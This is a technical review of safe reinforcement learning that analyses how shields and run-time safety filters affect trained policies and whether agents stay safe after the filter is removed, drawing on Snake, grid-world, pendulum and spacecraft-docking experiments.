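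A perfect filter would nonetheless eliminate SAILR's loss of return. SAILR's policy can fall short of the best policy's return by up to 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy would trigger the filter, and a perfect filter never blocks the best safe policy. Wagener and colleagues make the same point about their own ideal rule when the best policy is perfectly safe. In theory, then, designers could penalise interventions to prepare a policy for the filter's removal without giving up any return.

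*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives each state a risk budget, the expected cost that the agent may still incur. A shield mixes the agent's policy with the action that a learned critic rates safest, using just enough of the safe action to stay within the budget. The paper bounds the expected cost of this mixture, with a margin that depends on the critic's accuracy. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the agent's policy always chooses an action with an expected cost of 1, and the safest action has no cost. Ignoring discounting, the shield executes each action half the time. Without the shield, the agent always takes the first action, and its expected cost is 1, twice the budget.

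*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) defines a shielded decision process that is harder to classify, because it has no separate monitor to remove. The process adds a safety level to each state, the highest probability of failure that the agent may still accept. With each action, the agent also chooses safety levels for the possible next states, and the average of these levels can't exceed the current level. If the robot starts with a level of 5% and survives a shortcut with a 3% risk of falling, its new level is at most (0.05 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 2.1%, so it can't take another shortcut with the same risk.

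Every policy in this enlarged process that chooses its actions from the current state and safety level keeps the total probability of failure below the starting level, even before any training. The guarantee carries over to the original environment for a policy that keeps updating the safety level and chooses only among the actions that level permits, so in practice the shield is still running as part of the policy. If the designer removes both the updates and the restriction on actions, and keeps a network whose only input is the robot's position, the robot could take the shortcut every time.

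### A shield built into the final policy

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded data, so there are no new actions for a filter to correct during training. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) apply the shield while computing the policy.

The method first uses the data to estimate a range for the probability of each transition. For each action, it then computes the worst-case probability of either never reaching a target state or entering an unsafe state first, assuming the safest behaviour after that action. The shield allows the action if this probability is below a threshold θ. Finally, the method improves on the policy that collected the data, choosing only among allowed actions. Where data are scarce, it uses the old policy with its disallowed actions removed.

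This guarantee does hold for the final policy without a run-time filter. The policy gives every disallowed action a probability of exactly zero. Every action it can take also meets the threshold under the true probabilities, with a confidence level that the designer sets (90% in the experiments).

Galesloot and colleagues compute a policy that is a table with a row for each state, so the zero probabilities for blocked actions remain when the shield is removed. A neural network trained behind a mask can still choose blocked actions once the mask is removed, because it keeps its uncorrected scores for them. Their approach is therefore limited to problems small enough for a table. The largest they tested was a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states.

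Like the limit ε in other probabilistic shields, θ applies to each action separately and doesn't cap the overall chance of failure. With θ = 0.2, the setting for three of the four tasks, a policy could take a 19% risk at each of ten states in a row and fail 88% of the time.

Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times, and the finished policies were evaluated in the true environment. In all four tasks only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a policy with a negative average return must sometimes reach them, though a policy with a positive average may reach them too. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded policies almost never had a negative return. With little data they avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, while the unshielded policies fell into the holes and didn't reach the goal either. In the Pac-Man maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the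 average unshielded run at every dataset size.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The first assumption is that the model is accurate. A perfect filter requires knowing exactly which states are safe forever, and the enlarged process with safety levels requires the true transition probabilities wherever they affect safety. Using ranges of probabilities relaxes this requirement but takes a lot of data. In a model with 1,000 possible transitions and 90% overall confidence, the formula that Galesloot and colleagues use gives a margin of 22 percentage points for an action that appears 100 times in the data and 2.2 points for one that appears 10,000 times. They also assume the designer knows which transitions are possible. When no action in a state meets the threshold, their method allows the actions closest to it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

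*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield with data that the agent collects as it learns. To improve the model, the agent may have to try actions that the current shield blocks, so safety and exploration conflict.

SAILR can work without a model of the environment, but its danger estimates must be nearly right everywhere. If they differ from the true values by up to δ, the slack σ can be as large as (1 + γ)δ. At γ = 0.99, an error of half a percentage point then adds 0.995 to the bound, which makes it useless. Because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, one bad estimate is enough to do this. Planning further ahead reduces the slack, but only by a factor of γ per step, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 229 steps at γ = 0.99.

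The policy also has to be close to optimal. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100. To keep ε/|R̃| below 1% with a penalty of −1, the policy's return must be within 0.01 of the best possible return, a gap of one ten-thousandth of the maximum. Nobody knows the best possible return for a neural network on a realistic task, so nobody can check whether the policy is this close.

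The simpler inequality avoids the problem because testers can measure both terms on its right-hand side before removing the filter. They run the frozen policy with the filter on and count the episodes that contain a failure or an intervention. If 300 episodes contain neither, they can be 95% confident that the policy would fail in fewer than 1% of episodes without the filter, provided that the conditions stay the same. The inequality requires neither an optimal policy nor an accurate danger estimate.

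The intervention rate per step is misleading here. Krasowski and colleagues' pendulum agents, with the ordinary reward and a projection filter, needed interventions on at most 3% of steps. At that rate, if interventions were independent, about 95% of 100-step episodes would contain at least one, and the inequality would guarantee almost nothing. The agents might still be perfectly safe without the filter, since a filter can block harmless actions, but only a test without it can settle the question.

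## Experiments with shields built from formal models

Alshiekh and colleagues published one of the first accounts of shielded learning in 2017, but they never ran a trained policy without its shield. They defined safe reinforcement learning as finding the best policy while obeying the safety rule both in training and in use. A policy that keeps an accurate shield meets this safety requirement whatever actions it proposes.

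They therefore base their advice to keep the shield after training on argument rather than on an experiment. The advice applies whichever reward the learner stores when the shield replaces an action.

In one of their experiments, giving rejected actions the ordinary reward even worked better than penalising them, as long as the shield stayed on. A robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two coloured regions without hitting the walls or another agent that circled the centre. It learned by tabular Q-learning, could submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and updated its values for the rejected actions as well. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received the ordinary reward for rejected ones found the best path. Robots that received penalties or submitted one action at a time settled on worse paths.

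In theory, penalising a robot for proposing actions that the shield blocks shouldn't lower the best achievable return if the shield is accurate, so the penalised robots probably explored too little. But an engineer choosing a training method from these results would pick the one without the penalty, which gives the robot no reason to avoid blocked actions.

The other results also don't show whether a policy stays safe once its shield is removed. Without a shield, a simulated car learning to drive around a block was still hitting walls at the end of training. With a shield and no penalty, it never hit one and learned faster. Hitting a wall reduced the reward and forced a restart, so only the unshielded car experienced the consequences of a crash. On the water tank, all learners reached the best return, and the shielded ones did so sooner.

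### Removing the shield in two-player Snake

Könighofer and colleagues ran the missing test in 2022 on a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the snakes' heads collide, the game is a tie.

The snake chooses a direction only at crossings. While it travels down a corridor, the shield builds a small model of the next few moves, including the probability of each turn the opponent might take. At the next crossing, the shield blocks every exit whose risk of a collision within a fixed number of steps is above a limit λ. If every exit is above the limit, the shield blocks all but the safest.

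The time a shield's calculations take gives engineers a practical reason to run the policy without it. On one map, every calculation that looked up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but those that looked almost 30 steps ahead took more than 10 seconds on average, which is too slow for a game and for many robots.

A first experiment shows that a shield can hide an agent's failure to learn safe behavior. A simple Q-learning agent won 96 of 100 games with its shield on, while an agent that trained and played without one won 54. This learner's only input feature was the distance to the next apple, so it couldn't have learned to avoid the other snake, with or without a shield.

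The main experiment used a deep Q-learning agent, whose neural network received the map, both snakes and the apples as layers of an image. Könighofer and colleagues trained it for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with a plain shield at λ = 0.01, and with an informed shield at λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.5. The informed shields added a penalty of −100 for each blocked exit. At λ = 0.01 the shield blocks an exit with a 2% risk of collision, while at λ = 0.5 it blocks only exits where a collision is more likely than not.

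The experiments also used two reward schemes. A cautious agent earned 30 for each apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, but nothing for cutting off its opponent. A risk-seeking agent earned only 10 for each apple but 100 for any win. For this agent, cutting off the other snake was an attractive way to win, but it required getting close. Both agents received −100 for losing.

All the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one during training. Afterwards, each risk-seeking policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield at λ = 0.01.

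| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Wins lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Plain shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four agents were within 19 wins of each other, about the spread that luck alone would produce over 1,000 games. With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the agent trained behind a plain shield. The standard error of that difference is about 18 games, so the difference is too large to come from luck in the test games.

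Even the agent trained without a shield won 43 fewer times when it played without one than when it played with one. This difference measures how much the shield helps at run time when an agent has already learned to act safely on its own. Compared with that agent, the one trained with the plain shield lost 165 more wins when its shield was removed, and the agents trained with the informed shields lost 100 and 141 more.

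The table has only one policy for each kind of training, so a different random seed might have changed the results. The gap of 172 wins is probably too large to be due to the seed alone, but the gap of 35 between the two informed shields may not be.

Without a shield, the four policies rank in the same order by average reward, though the averages don't quite fit the reward scheme. A policy with 698 wins and 302 losses should average 39.6 before counting any apples, but its reported average is 39.06, so the win counts are safer to rely on.

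Könighofer and colleagues counted a safety violation whenever the agent lost a game through a collision. Every 10,000 training steps, they counted violations over 1,000 games played without a shield, and they plotted the counts but did not tabulate them. In the plots, agents trained without a shield had fewer collisions than agents trained with one, and the difference was larger for the risk-seeking agent.

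The table allows a rough estimate of the final collision counts. With the shield on, no policy lost through a collision, so in the 75 to 94 games each failed to win, the opponent ate its apples first. Without the shield, the policies failed to win 130, 302, 224 and 259 games, in table order, which are upper limits on their collisions. If the opponents still won as often by eating apples, collisions would account for the whole increase, shown in the last column (43, 208, 143 and 184). The true numbers are probably higher, because some collisions would have ended games the opponent was going to win anyway.

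### Why the penalties taught so little

The cautious agent again played better and collided less without a shield when it had also been trained without one. Training with the plain shield or the informed shield at λ = 0.5 taught it little about avoiding collisions, but training with the strict informed shield, at λ = 0.01, considerably reduced its collisions without the shield. One likely reason is that the cautious agent's reward and penalties encourage the same behavior. It earns its reward from apples and stays away from the other snake, while the risk-seeking agent earns its biggest reward in the same places where the shield penalizes it.

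Könighofer and colleagues offer a different explanation for why a penalty of −100 for each blocked exit wasn't enough. The penalty applies to moves that could lead to a collision later rather than immediately, and this delay may make the danger harder to learn. An unshielded agent receives its penalty when it crashes, and Q-learning then passes the loss back to earlier crossings.

Comparing the two thresholds partly tests this explanation. A strict shield steps in early, when a collision is only a remote possibility, so the snake rarely reaches the positions just before a crash. A permissive shield steps in later, when a crash is likely and usually closer. If distance were the main problem, the permissive informed shield should have produced the safer policy. It clearly didn't for the cautious agent, and the risk-seeking agent won 741 games when trained with the permissive shield and 776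 when trained with the strict one.

This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the threshold also affects how many exits the shield penalises. A permissive shield penalises fewer, so the agent gets less information about which exits are dangerous. A cleaner test would keep λ at 0.01 and reduce the number of steps the shield looks ahead, which would bring the penalties closer to the crash.

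The size of the penalty is a less likely cause. The penalty equals the reward for losing the game, and the agent receives it immediately for an action that it never carries out. If the agent treats the penalty as the end of the game, a blocked exit has the same value as a certain defeat, and the agent should rank blocked exits below allowed ones in every position it trained on.

The unshielded snake may do badly because it reaches positions it didn't train on. One bad exit can leave it where every exit is risky, and it can't tell from its penalties which is the least bad, because the strict shield gives the same −100 penalty to a 2% risk as to a 90% risk. The agent trained with the permissive shield entered more of these positions during training but did no better. It also received fewer penalties, which may have offset the extra experience, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

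### Switching the shield off during training

Another way to give an agent experience of danger is to remove the shield before training ends. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six small grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The largest task has 5,976 states.

Because the agent can't see its exact state, the shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in. It works as a mask, allowing an action only if the agent will still be able to avoid every bad state and eventually reach its goal, whichever of those states it is actually in. Computing the mask requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

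The tasks differ in what a failure costs the agent.

| Task | Goal | Reward for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and deliver it, leaving dangerous rocks alone | −10 |
| Refuel | Cross the grid without a collision or an empty battery | None, but the episode ends |
| Evade | Reach a door without being caught by a faster robot | None listed |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner while keeping away from patrolling robots | −1,000 |
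| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves the grid | −1,000 |
| Obstacle | Find the way out of a maze with traps | −1,000 |

The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simple on-policy method that updates the policy from complete episodes. They trained for 5,000 episodes on each task in one of four settings. In two of these settings, the shield was on for the first 1,000 episodes. It was then either removed at once (sudden switch-off) or applied with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0 (gradual switch-off). The agents kept learning in both cases.

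The results are averages over the six tasks. The percentages are not from the paper and assume 5,000 episodes in each column.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 (63%) | 1,023 (20%) |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 (37%) | 502 (10%) |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 (0.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |

The paper's caption labels these numbers as violations per episode, but it adds that an agent can have at most one violation per episode, so they must be totals. The number of episodes behind the last column is less certain. Carr and colleagues normally tested an agent for 10 episodes after every 100 training episodes, which makes 500 test episodes in all. That is too few for 1,023 violations, so the final test must have been larger. The caption can be read as giving 5,000 episodes for both columns. If the real number is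 different but the same in every row, the percentages in the last column change but the ratios between the rows don't.

Carr and colleagues conclude that agents remain safe after initially learning behind a shield. Their results support this when the shield is switched off gradually, as those agents committed about 1 violation for every 200 committed by agents that never had a shield. When the shield was switched off suddenly, agents still committed about half as many violations as agents that never had one.

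By the end, the switch-off agents had trained for up to 4,000 episodes with the shield off or fading, four times as long as they had trained behind it. The final counts therefore reflect how well they learned to do without the shield, and neither result measures what happens when a shielded policy is frozen and its shield removed. The results for the permanent shield don't measure this either, because those agents kept their shield during the final test.

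The violations during training give some idea of what a frozen test would have shown. The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so the 1,867 violations after its sudden removal happened in the other 4,000, a rate of 47%. If the rate had fallen to about 10% by the end, it must have been well above 47% earlier, most likely soon after the removal, when the agents still depended heavily on the shield.

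### Why gradual removal worked better

Both groups of switch-off agents trained the same way for their first 1,000 episodes, so they should have had the same habits when removal of the shield began. The difference between them comes from what happened after that. Suppose the delivery robot from earlier sections has learned to propose "ahead" at all ten ledges. If its shield is removed all at once, it falls at the first ledge in every episode, so it stops reaching the goal and gets no more practice on the rest of the route.

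If the shield lets through 1% of the actions it would normally block, the robot still completes about 90% of its routes. The occasional fall gives a return clearly lower than usual, and the robot can correct its behaviour at one ledge while it continues to practise at the others.

This mechanism is plausible, but the results can't confirm it. Carr and colleagues say only that p decays according to a learning rate. If p fell slowly, the shield was still blocking many actions for much of training, which would help explain why there were only 27 violations. This doubt applies less to the 5 violations after training, provided p had reached zero by then. Engineers who train on physical machines would also have to accept the 27 violations during training.

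On these grids, agents whose shield was suddenly switched off were safer than agents that never had one, while in Snake the agents that trained behind a shield were less safe than the one that trained without it. One difference is that the grid agents kept training after the switch-off, while the Snake agents had no chance to adapt. Another is that the unshielded agents on the grids started out weak. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. In Evade, random actions led to the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. Many unshielded agents therefore had little successful experience to learn from.

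Hidden information also made it harder to learn safe behaviour directly. In one Obstacle episode, an agent trained with deep Q-learning couldn't determine which of two columns it was in. It assigned a move south a value of 784, the highest of its four options, and hit a trap. When it could determine that it was in the more dangerous column, it assigned the same move a value of −456. It had learned about the trap but took the risk when its position was uncertain. When Carr and colleagues let the agents observe the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy on all six tasks, even without a shield. The shield's advantage over unshielded training may therefore be much smaller in fully observable tasks such as Snake.

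In another Obstacle experiment, blocking dangerous actions helped an agent learn more than telling it which actions were dangerous. The unshielded agent received its observation, the set of states it might be in and the list of actions that the shield would allow, but it learned far less well than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

Carr and colleagues plot rewards for agents whose shield was switched off. These agents also received the set of possible states as an input and can't run without it. Computing that set requires a model of the environment, so the model is still needed after the shield is removed. The method would be of little help to an engineer who wants to drop the shield because the model is unreliable in deployment.

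The violation counts aren't broken down by task, so the averages could hide large differences. Refuel is a plausible source of the remaining violations. Running out of battery there has no penalty beyond ending the episode, and an agent that risks it can often reach the goal in under 13 steps. When episodes were very short, such an agent outperformed a shielded one, which turned back to recharge. Removing the shield should matter less in Evade, where it mostly blocks moves with a very low probability of collision.

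### Shielding tools since 2022

Later work on formal shields has mostly made them easier to build and use. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the shield as a safeguard for both learning and deployment, as Alshiekh and colleagues did in 2017.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) presents a toolkit for building shields from formal models. Its Python library, TempestPy, takes a model of the environment and a safety rule, then computes and stores the risk of every action in every state. The user chooses a risk threshold and adds the shield to the training environment as a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its surroundings. The toolkit also includes MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with random events and other moving agents, and generates their models automatically. The paper uses the toolkit to compare shielded with unshielded learning.

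The same design would make removal tests easy to run. Experimenters could run a frozen policy with the wrapper on and off, or turn it on for only some of the steps to repeat the gradual removal on tasks where the agent sees the full state. They could also train agents at many thresholds, rather than the Snake study's two, without recomputing the stored risks, because those don't depend on the threshold.

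The toolkit lets the user choose what the shield executes in place of an unsafe action, and this choice could affect the outcome of such tests. The options include a fixed action such as braking, the safest available action, and the safe action that the agent values most. The last option disturbs training least, but with the ordinary reward it produces the tie in value between blocked and safe actions. An engineer who plans to remove the shield later may be better off with braking.

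## The 880-agent study of run time assurance

The Snake experiment tested frozen policies without their shield, but it had only one policy for each kind of training. Hamilton and colleagues ran the same kind of test in July 2022 with 880 trained agents. They froze each agent and ran it 100 times with a filter and 100 times without. They concluded that agents sometimes come to depend on a filter, that a penalty makes this less likely, that one filter design avoids it best, and that PPO agents are more prone to it than SAC agents. The results for every setting, which are in their appendix, support some of these conclusions much better than others.

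### Tasks, filters and training set-ups

The simplest task is to keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps of 0.05 seconds each. The pendulum starts up to 0.8 radians from vertical, and the episode ends if it tilts by more than 1 radian. The highest possible return is 1,000.

In the other two tasks, a 12-kilogram spacecraft has to dock with another one, in two or three dimensions. It starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres away, and docks by coming within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres a second. If it arrives any faster, it crashes. It also fails if it strays beyond 200 metres or takes too long.

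The main safety rule in docking is a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. At a distance of d metres, the limit is 0.2 + 0.00205d metres a second, which is 0.51 at 150 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. The limit at 20 metres is still higher than the docking speed of 0.2, so an agent can obey the rule throughout its approach and still crash. A spacecraft can also break the limit and then slow down again, so Hamilton and colleagues count violations in steps.

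The pendulum has one filter, the implicit simplex filter described earlier. Docking has four filters, which are explicit and implicit versions of a simplex filter and a barrier filter.

Hamilton and colleagues trained agents in five ways:

- without a filter, on the plain reward
- without a filter, with a penalty for breaking the speed limit
- behind a filter, with the ordinary reward for replaced actions
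- behind a filter, with an intervention penalty
- behind a filter, with corrected-action training

The study left out the violation penalty on the pendulum, where a violation ends the episode anyway. That leaves 88 combinations of task, filter, algorithm and training method, each run with ten random seeds.

The docking reward gives 0.0125 for each metre of progress, 1 for docking and −1 for failing. According to the paper's list of rewards, the set-ups with penalties add −0.001 for each step at which the filter intervenes and at least −0.1 for each step above the speed limit. The test returns include these penalties even for agents that trained without them. A spacecraft that docks every time but speeds on the way can therefore have a return of about −18, while one that docks within the speed limit gets about 2.

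### PPO agents with and without the filter

On the pendulum, removing the filter made almost no difference unless the agents had used corrected-action training. PPO agents trained in the other three ways stayed upright for all 200 steps of every test episode, and the filter never had to act. SAC agents trained behind the filter with the ordinary reward averaged 199.807 steps per episode without it. Given the reported standard deviation of 6.1, this means one episode in 1,000 failed, after seven steps. As expected, this task could hardly reveal any dependence on the filter.

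The docking tasks are a better test. The next table gives results for PPO agents on the two-dimensional version. Each cell shows the share of episodes in which the spacecraft docked, first with the filter on and then with it off. Brackets show the average number of violations per episode with the filter off. Each figure is an average over ten agents and 1,000 episodes.

| Training | Explicit simplex | Explicit barrier | Implicit simplex | Implicit barrier |
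|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, plain reward | 0.60 → 0.47 (132) | 0.61 → 0.37 (126) | 0.73 → 0.27 (144) | 0.49 → 0.20 (144) |
| No filter, violation penalty | 0.67 → 0.68 (1.1) | 0.68 → 0.69 (1.2) | 0.91 → 0.93 (1.0) | 0.78 → 0.76 (1.0) |
| Filter, ordinary reward | 0.85 → 0.83 (155) | 0.96 → 0.23 (127) | 0.92 → 0.34 (148) | 0.96 → 0.19 (115) |
| Filter, intervention penalty | 0.88 → 0.89 (1.2) | 0.93 → 0.80 (153) | 0.73 → 0.46 (148) | 0.95 → 0.77 (156) |
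| Filter, corrected actions | 0.00 → 0.00 (18) | 0.00 → 0.00 (21) | 0.02 → 0.00 (90) | 0.00 → 0.00 (21) |

Hamilton and colleagues use the implicit simplex filter as their main example. When the filter was removed, success fell from 0.92 to 0.34 for agents trained behind it with the ordinary reward, and from 0.73 to 0.46 for those trained behind it with an intervention penalty. Agents trained without a filter but with a violation penalty docked about as often without the filter (0.93) as with it (0.91). From these numbers alone, we would conclude that training behind a filter makes an agent dependent on it and that the intervention penalty only partly prevents this.

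The explicit simplex filter gave a much better result. When agents trained behind it with a penalty, they docked in 88% of episodes with the filter and 89% without it. Without the filter, they broke the speed limit on only 1.2 steps of an average 703-step episode. The unfiltered agents with a violation penalty also broke the limit about once per episode.

### Speeding without a filter

The agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke the speed limit often. In the explicit simplex group, they broke it on 132 steps per episode, compared with 155 for agents trained behind the filter with the ordinary reward. Averaged over all four groups, the counts were 137 for agents trained without a filter and 136 for those trained with one. When run without a filter, the filter-trained agents also docked slightly more often, at 40% against 33%. So in two dimensions, when the reward ignored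 the speed limit, agents trained behind a filter were about as unsafe as agents trained without one.

The plain reward encourages speeding because it doesn't include the speed limit and PPO used a discount factor of about 0.989, which halves the value of a reward for every 61 steps of delay. At the start of an episode, a docking bonus of 1 is worth 0.02 if it arrives after 327 steps and 0.21 if it arrives after 137. Agents trained behind the explicit barrier filter with the plain reward averaged 327 steps per episode with the filter and 137 without it.

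Each step lasts one second, so a spacecraft that obeys the speed limit needs at least 250 steps to dock from 100 metres and 360 from 150 metres. The 327-step flights must have been close to the limit nearly all the way. The filter intervened on 288 of the 327 steps. The agent kept commanding more speed than the filter allowed, without penalty because the executed speed was the same. Without the filter, the spacecraft flew at the commanded speed, and the share of successful dockings fell from 96% to 23%.

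Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence on run time assurance (RTA), the filter, "can only happen if the agent is trained with RTA". But agents that had never trained with a filter also fit their definition of dependence. In the implicit simplex group, such agents trained on the ordinary reward docked in 73% of episodes with the filter and 27% without it, and their return fell from 1.7 to −22.1. Agents trained behind the filter with the same reward lost 58 percentage points of success, so only about 11 of those points could be an effect of training behind the filter.

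The definition also misses some unsafe agents. Agents trained with the ordinary reward behind the explicit simplex filter docked almost as often without it, and their return rose from −22.5 to −18.3. They therefore count as independent of the filter under the study's criterion, although they broke the speed limit 155 times per episode.

### Penalties and filter types

When the reward included a penalty for violations, agents trained without a filter averaged about one violation per episode in all four groups. Among agents trained behind a filter with a penalty for interventions, only the explicit simplex group did as well, and the other three groups had around 150 violations each.

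The penalty for an intervention was only 0.001, though, which equals the reward for 8 centimetres of progress. The penalty for a step above the speed limit was at least 0.1, the reward for 8 metres. A spacecraft approaching at 0.4 metres a second might have to slow to 0.3 to stop triggering the filter. It would then lose 0.00125 of progress reward per step to avoid 0.001 in penalties, so it would do slightly better by letting the filter intervene. The unfiltered agents would never gain by speeding, because no speed they could reach in this task would earn an extra 0.1 per step.

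Hamilton and colleagues tested only one intervention penalty per task, −0.001 in docking and −1 on the pendulum, and left the effect of its size for future work. Comparing unfiltered agents that had a violation penalty with filtered agents that had an intervention penalty therefore does not separate the effect of the filter from the effect of a penalty a hundred times smaller.

They conclude that the explicit simplex filter is the best for training. They argue that a simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent try more things, whereas a barrier filter steers the agent away from the boundary early and so produces repetitive data. This fits the theory that barrier filters make values flat beyond the boundary, but it doesn't explain the results for the implicit simplex filter, which also intervenes only at the last moment. Penalised PPO agents trained with that filter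 had 148 violations per episode in two dimensions and 1.2 in three.

The returns with the filter on suggest another explanation, that filtered training did allow some violations. Hamilton and colleagues describe it as allowing none. If that were true, an agent that trained behind the explicit simplex filter with the ordinary reward and docked in 85% of episodes should have had a return of about 1.7 with the filter on, since its 242 interventions per episode would subtract only 0.24. Its return was −22.5. Only the speeding penalty is large enough to account for the gap, and it must have applied on as many as 240 steps per episode.

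The filter was therefore probably letting the spacecraft slightly exceed the limit for long stretches. Even a tiny excess incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, later warned that a barrier filter can fail this way when it does not act often enough, because it is designed for continuous control.

If the penalised agents were trained on the rewards as the paper lists them, they would have received the large speeding penalty whenever their filter leaked. The middle columns of the next table give the return, with the filter on, of agents trained with the ordinary reward. A strongly negative return means that the filter leaked. The last columns give the violations per episode, with the filter off, of agents trained with an intervention penalty behind the same filter.

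| Task and filter | Return with ordinary reward, filter on: PPO | SAC | Violations with penalty, filter off: PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D explicit simplex | −22.5 | −14.6 | 1.2 | 59 |
| 3D explicit simplex | −24.5 | −56.3 | 1.0 | 36 |
| 3D implicit simplex | −33.3 | −56.7 | 1.2 | 26 |
| 3D explicit barrier | −35.8 | −14.5 | 6.0 | 270 |
| 2D explicit barrier | −18.8 | −0.1 | 153 | 283 |
| 2D implicit barrier | −17.5 | 0.0 | 156 | 320 |
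| 2D implicit simplex | 2.0 | 0.5 | 148 | 341 |

For both algorithms, the three simplex filters that leaked also led to the fewest violations after removal, while the one that didn't leak led to heavy dependence. The PPO agents trained behind the two-dimensional barrier filters were an exception, because they became dependent even though those filters leaked. With a penalty, these agents learned to stay legal while the filter was on, and their returns rose to 1.8 and 2.0. But the filter still intervened on about 200 steps per episode, for a total penalty of 0.2, so the agents had learned to avoid the large penalty and tolerate the small one.

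This explanation is inferred from the printed results, and Hamilton and colleagues didn't test it. If it is right, the explicit simplex filter performed best partly because it was imperfect, and a stricter version might have left agents more dependent on it. This would be easy to test by training agents with an intervention penalty of −0.1 behind a filter that lets no unsafe actions through.

The table leaves out the implicit barrier filter in three dimensions, which seems to have malfunctioned. Hamilton and colleagues trained three groups of PPO agents behind it, one with the ordinary reward, one with a penalty and one with corrected actions. With the filter on, all three groups had an average return of −10.4772, average length of 727.078 steps and success rate of 2.9%. The three SAC groups also matched each other to the last printed digit. The filter intervened on nearly every step, so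 it was almost certainly controlling the spacecraft regardless of what the agents proposed.

Those agents never docked without the filter, so we can't learn anything from them about implicit barrier filters that work. Hamilton and colleagues base their preference for explicit filters partly on this case. If we exclude it, the evidence against implicit filters comes mainly from the two-dimensional simplex filter, because the two barrier filters gave nearly the same results in two dimensions.

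### Does dependence mainly affect PPO?

Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the filter was more common in their on-policy results than in their off-policy ones. In docking, however, agents trained with SAC, the off-policy algorithm, almost never succeeded. Their highest success rate in any of the 40 settings was 11% with the filter on and 4% with it off. Hamilton and colleagues explain that they chose the reward values with PPO, the on-policy algorithm, in mind. Because the SAC agents rarely succeeded even with the filter on, their docking success rates can't show whether they depended on it.

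Violation counts are more informative. For SAC in two-dimensional docking, the average number of violations per episode with the filter off was:

| Training | Explicit simplex | Explicit barrier | Implicit simplex | Implicit barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, plain reward | 375 | 377 | 312 | 336 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 18 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| Filter, ordinary reward | 398 | 251 | 357 | 267 |
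| Filter, intervention penalty | 59 | 283 | 341 | 320 |
| Filter, corrected actions | 295 | 270 | 287 | 261 |

SAC episodes were usually much longer than PPO episodes, so the two algorithms' violation counts aren't directly comparable. As with PPO, though, SAC agents trained with an intervention penalty behind three of the four filters broke the speed limit about as often as agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. These penalised SAC agents had returns close to zero with the filter on and between −42 and −47 without it. In three dimensions with the explicit barrier filter, SAC was clearly worse than PPO, with 270 violations per episode compared with 6.

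So the docking results don't show that dependence is mainly an on-policy problem. SAC could be expected to ignore a penalty as small as 0.001. It ran with a randomness temperature of 0.2, so in a choice between two otherwise equal actions, it would still choose the penalized, blocked action 49.9% of the time.

A later experiment on a different task had a similar result. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots to reach their goals without hitting each other or obstacles. SAC agents trained with a barrier filter collided in 98% of episodes when run without it.

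### Corrected actions

Corrected-action training gave by far the worst results for PPO. In docking, none of the agents trained this way docked without the filter, and almost none docked with it. The explicit simplex filter in two dimensions intervened on every step of a typical episode. Without it, the spacecraft crashed or left the area after an average of 18 steps. The violation counts for these agents are low in the table only because their episodes were so short.

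Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter intervened so often near the boundary that the agents couldn't explore other options. The sizes of the corrections suggest a more specific cause. Thrust is limited to 1 in each direction, but the average correction by the explicit simplex filter was 12.8 in two dimensions and 19.5 in three. For PPO agents trained with the ordinary reward, it was less than 1 in both. The agents' proposals had moved far outside the range of possible commands, as we would expect if PPO updates were pushing them away from the executed actions because the policy hadn't chosen those actions.

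The pendulum results were better but still poor. With the filter on, PPO agents with corrected actions kept the pendulum upright for 200 steps, but they needed about 28 interventions per episode and their return was 851 instead of about 988. Without the filter, they lasted only about 65 steps on average. This was the only PPO set-up that failed on the pendulum when the filter was removed.

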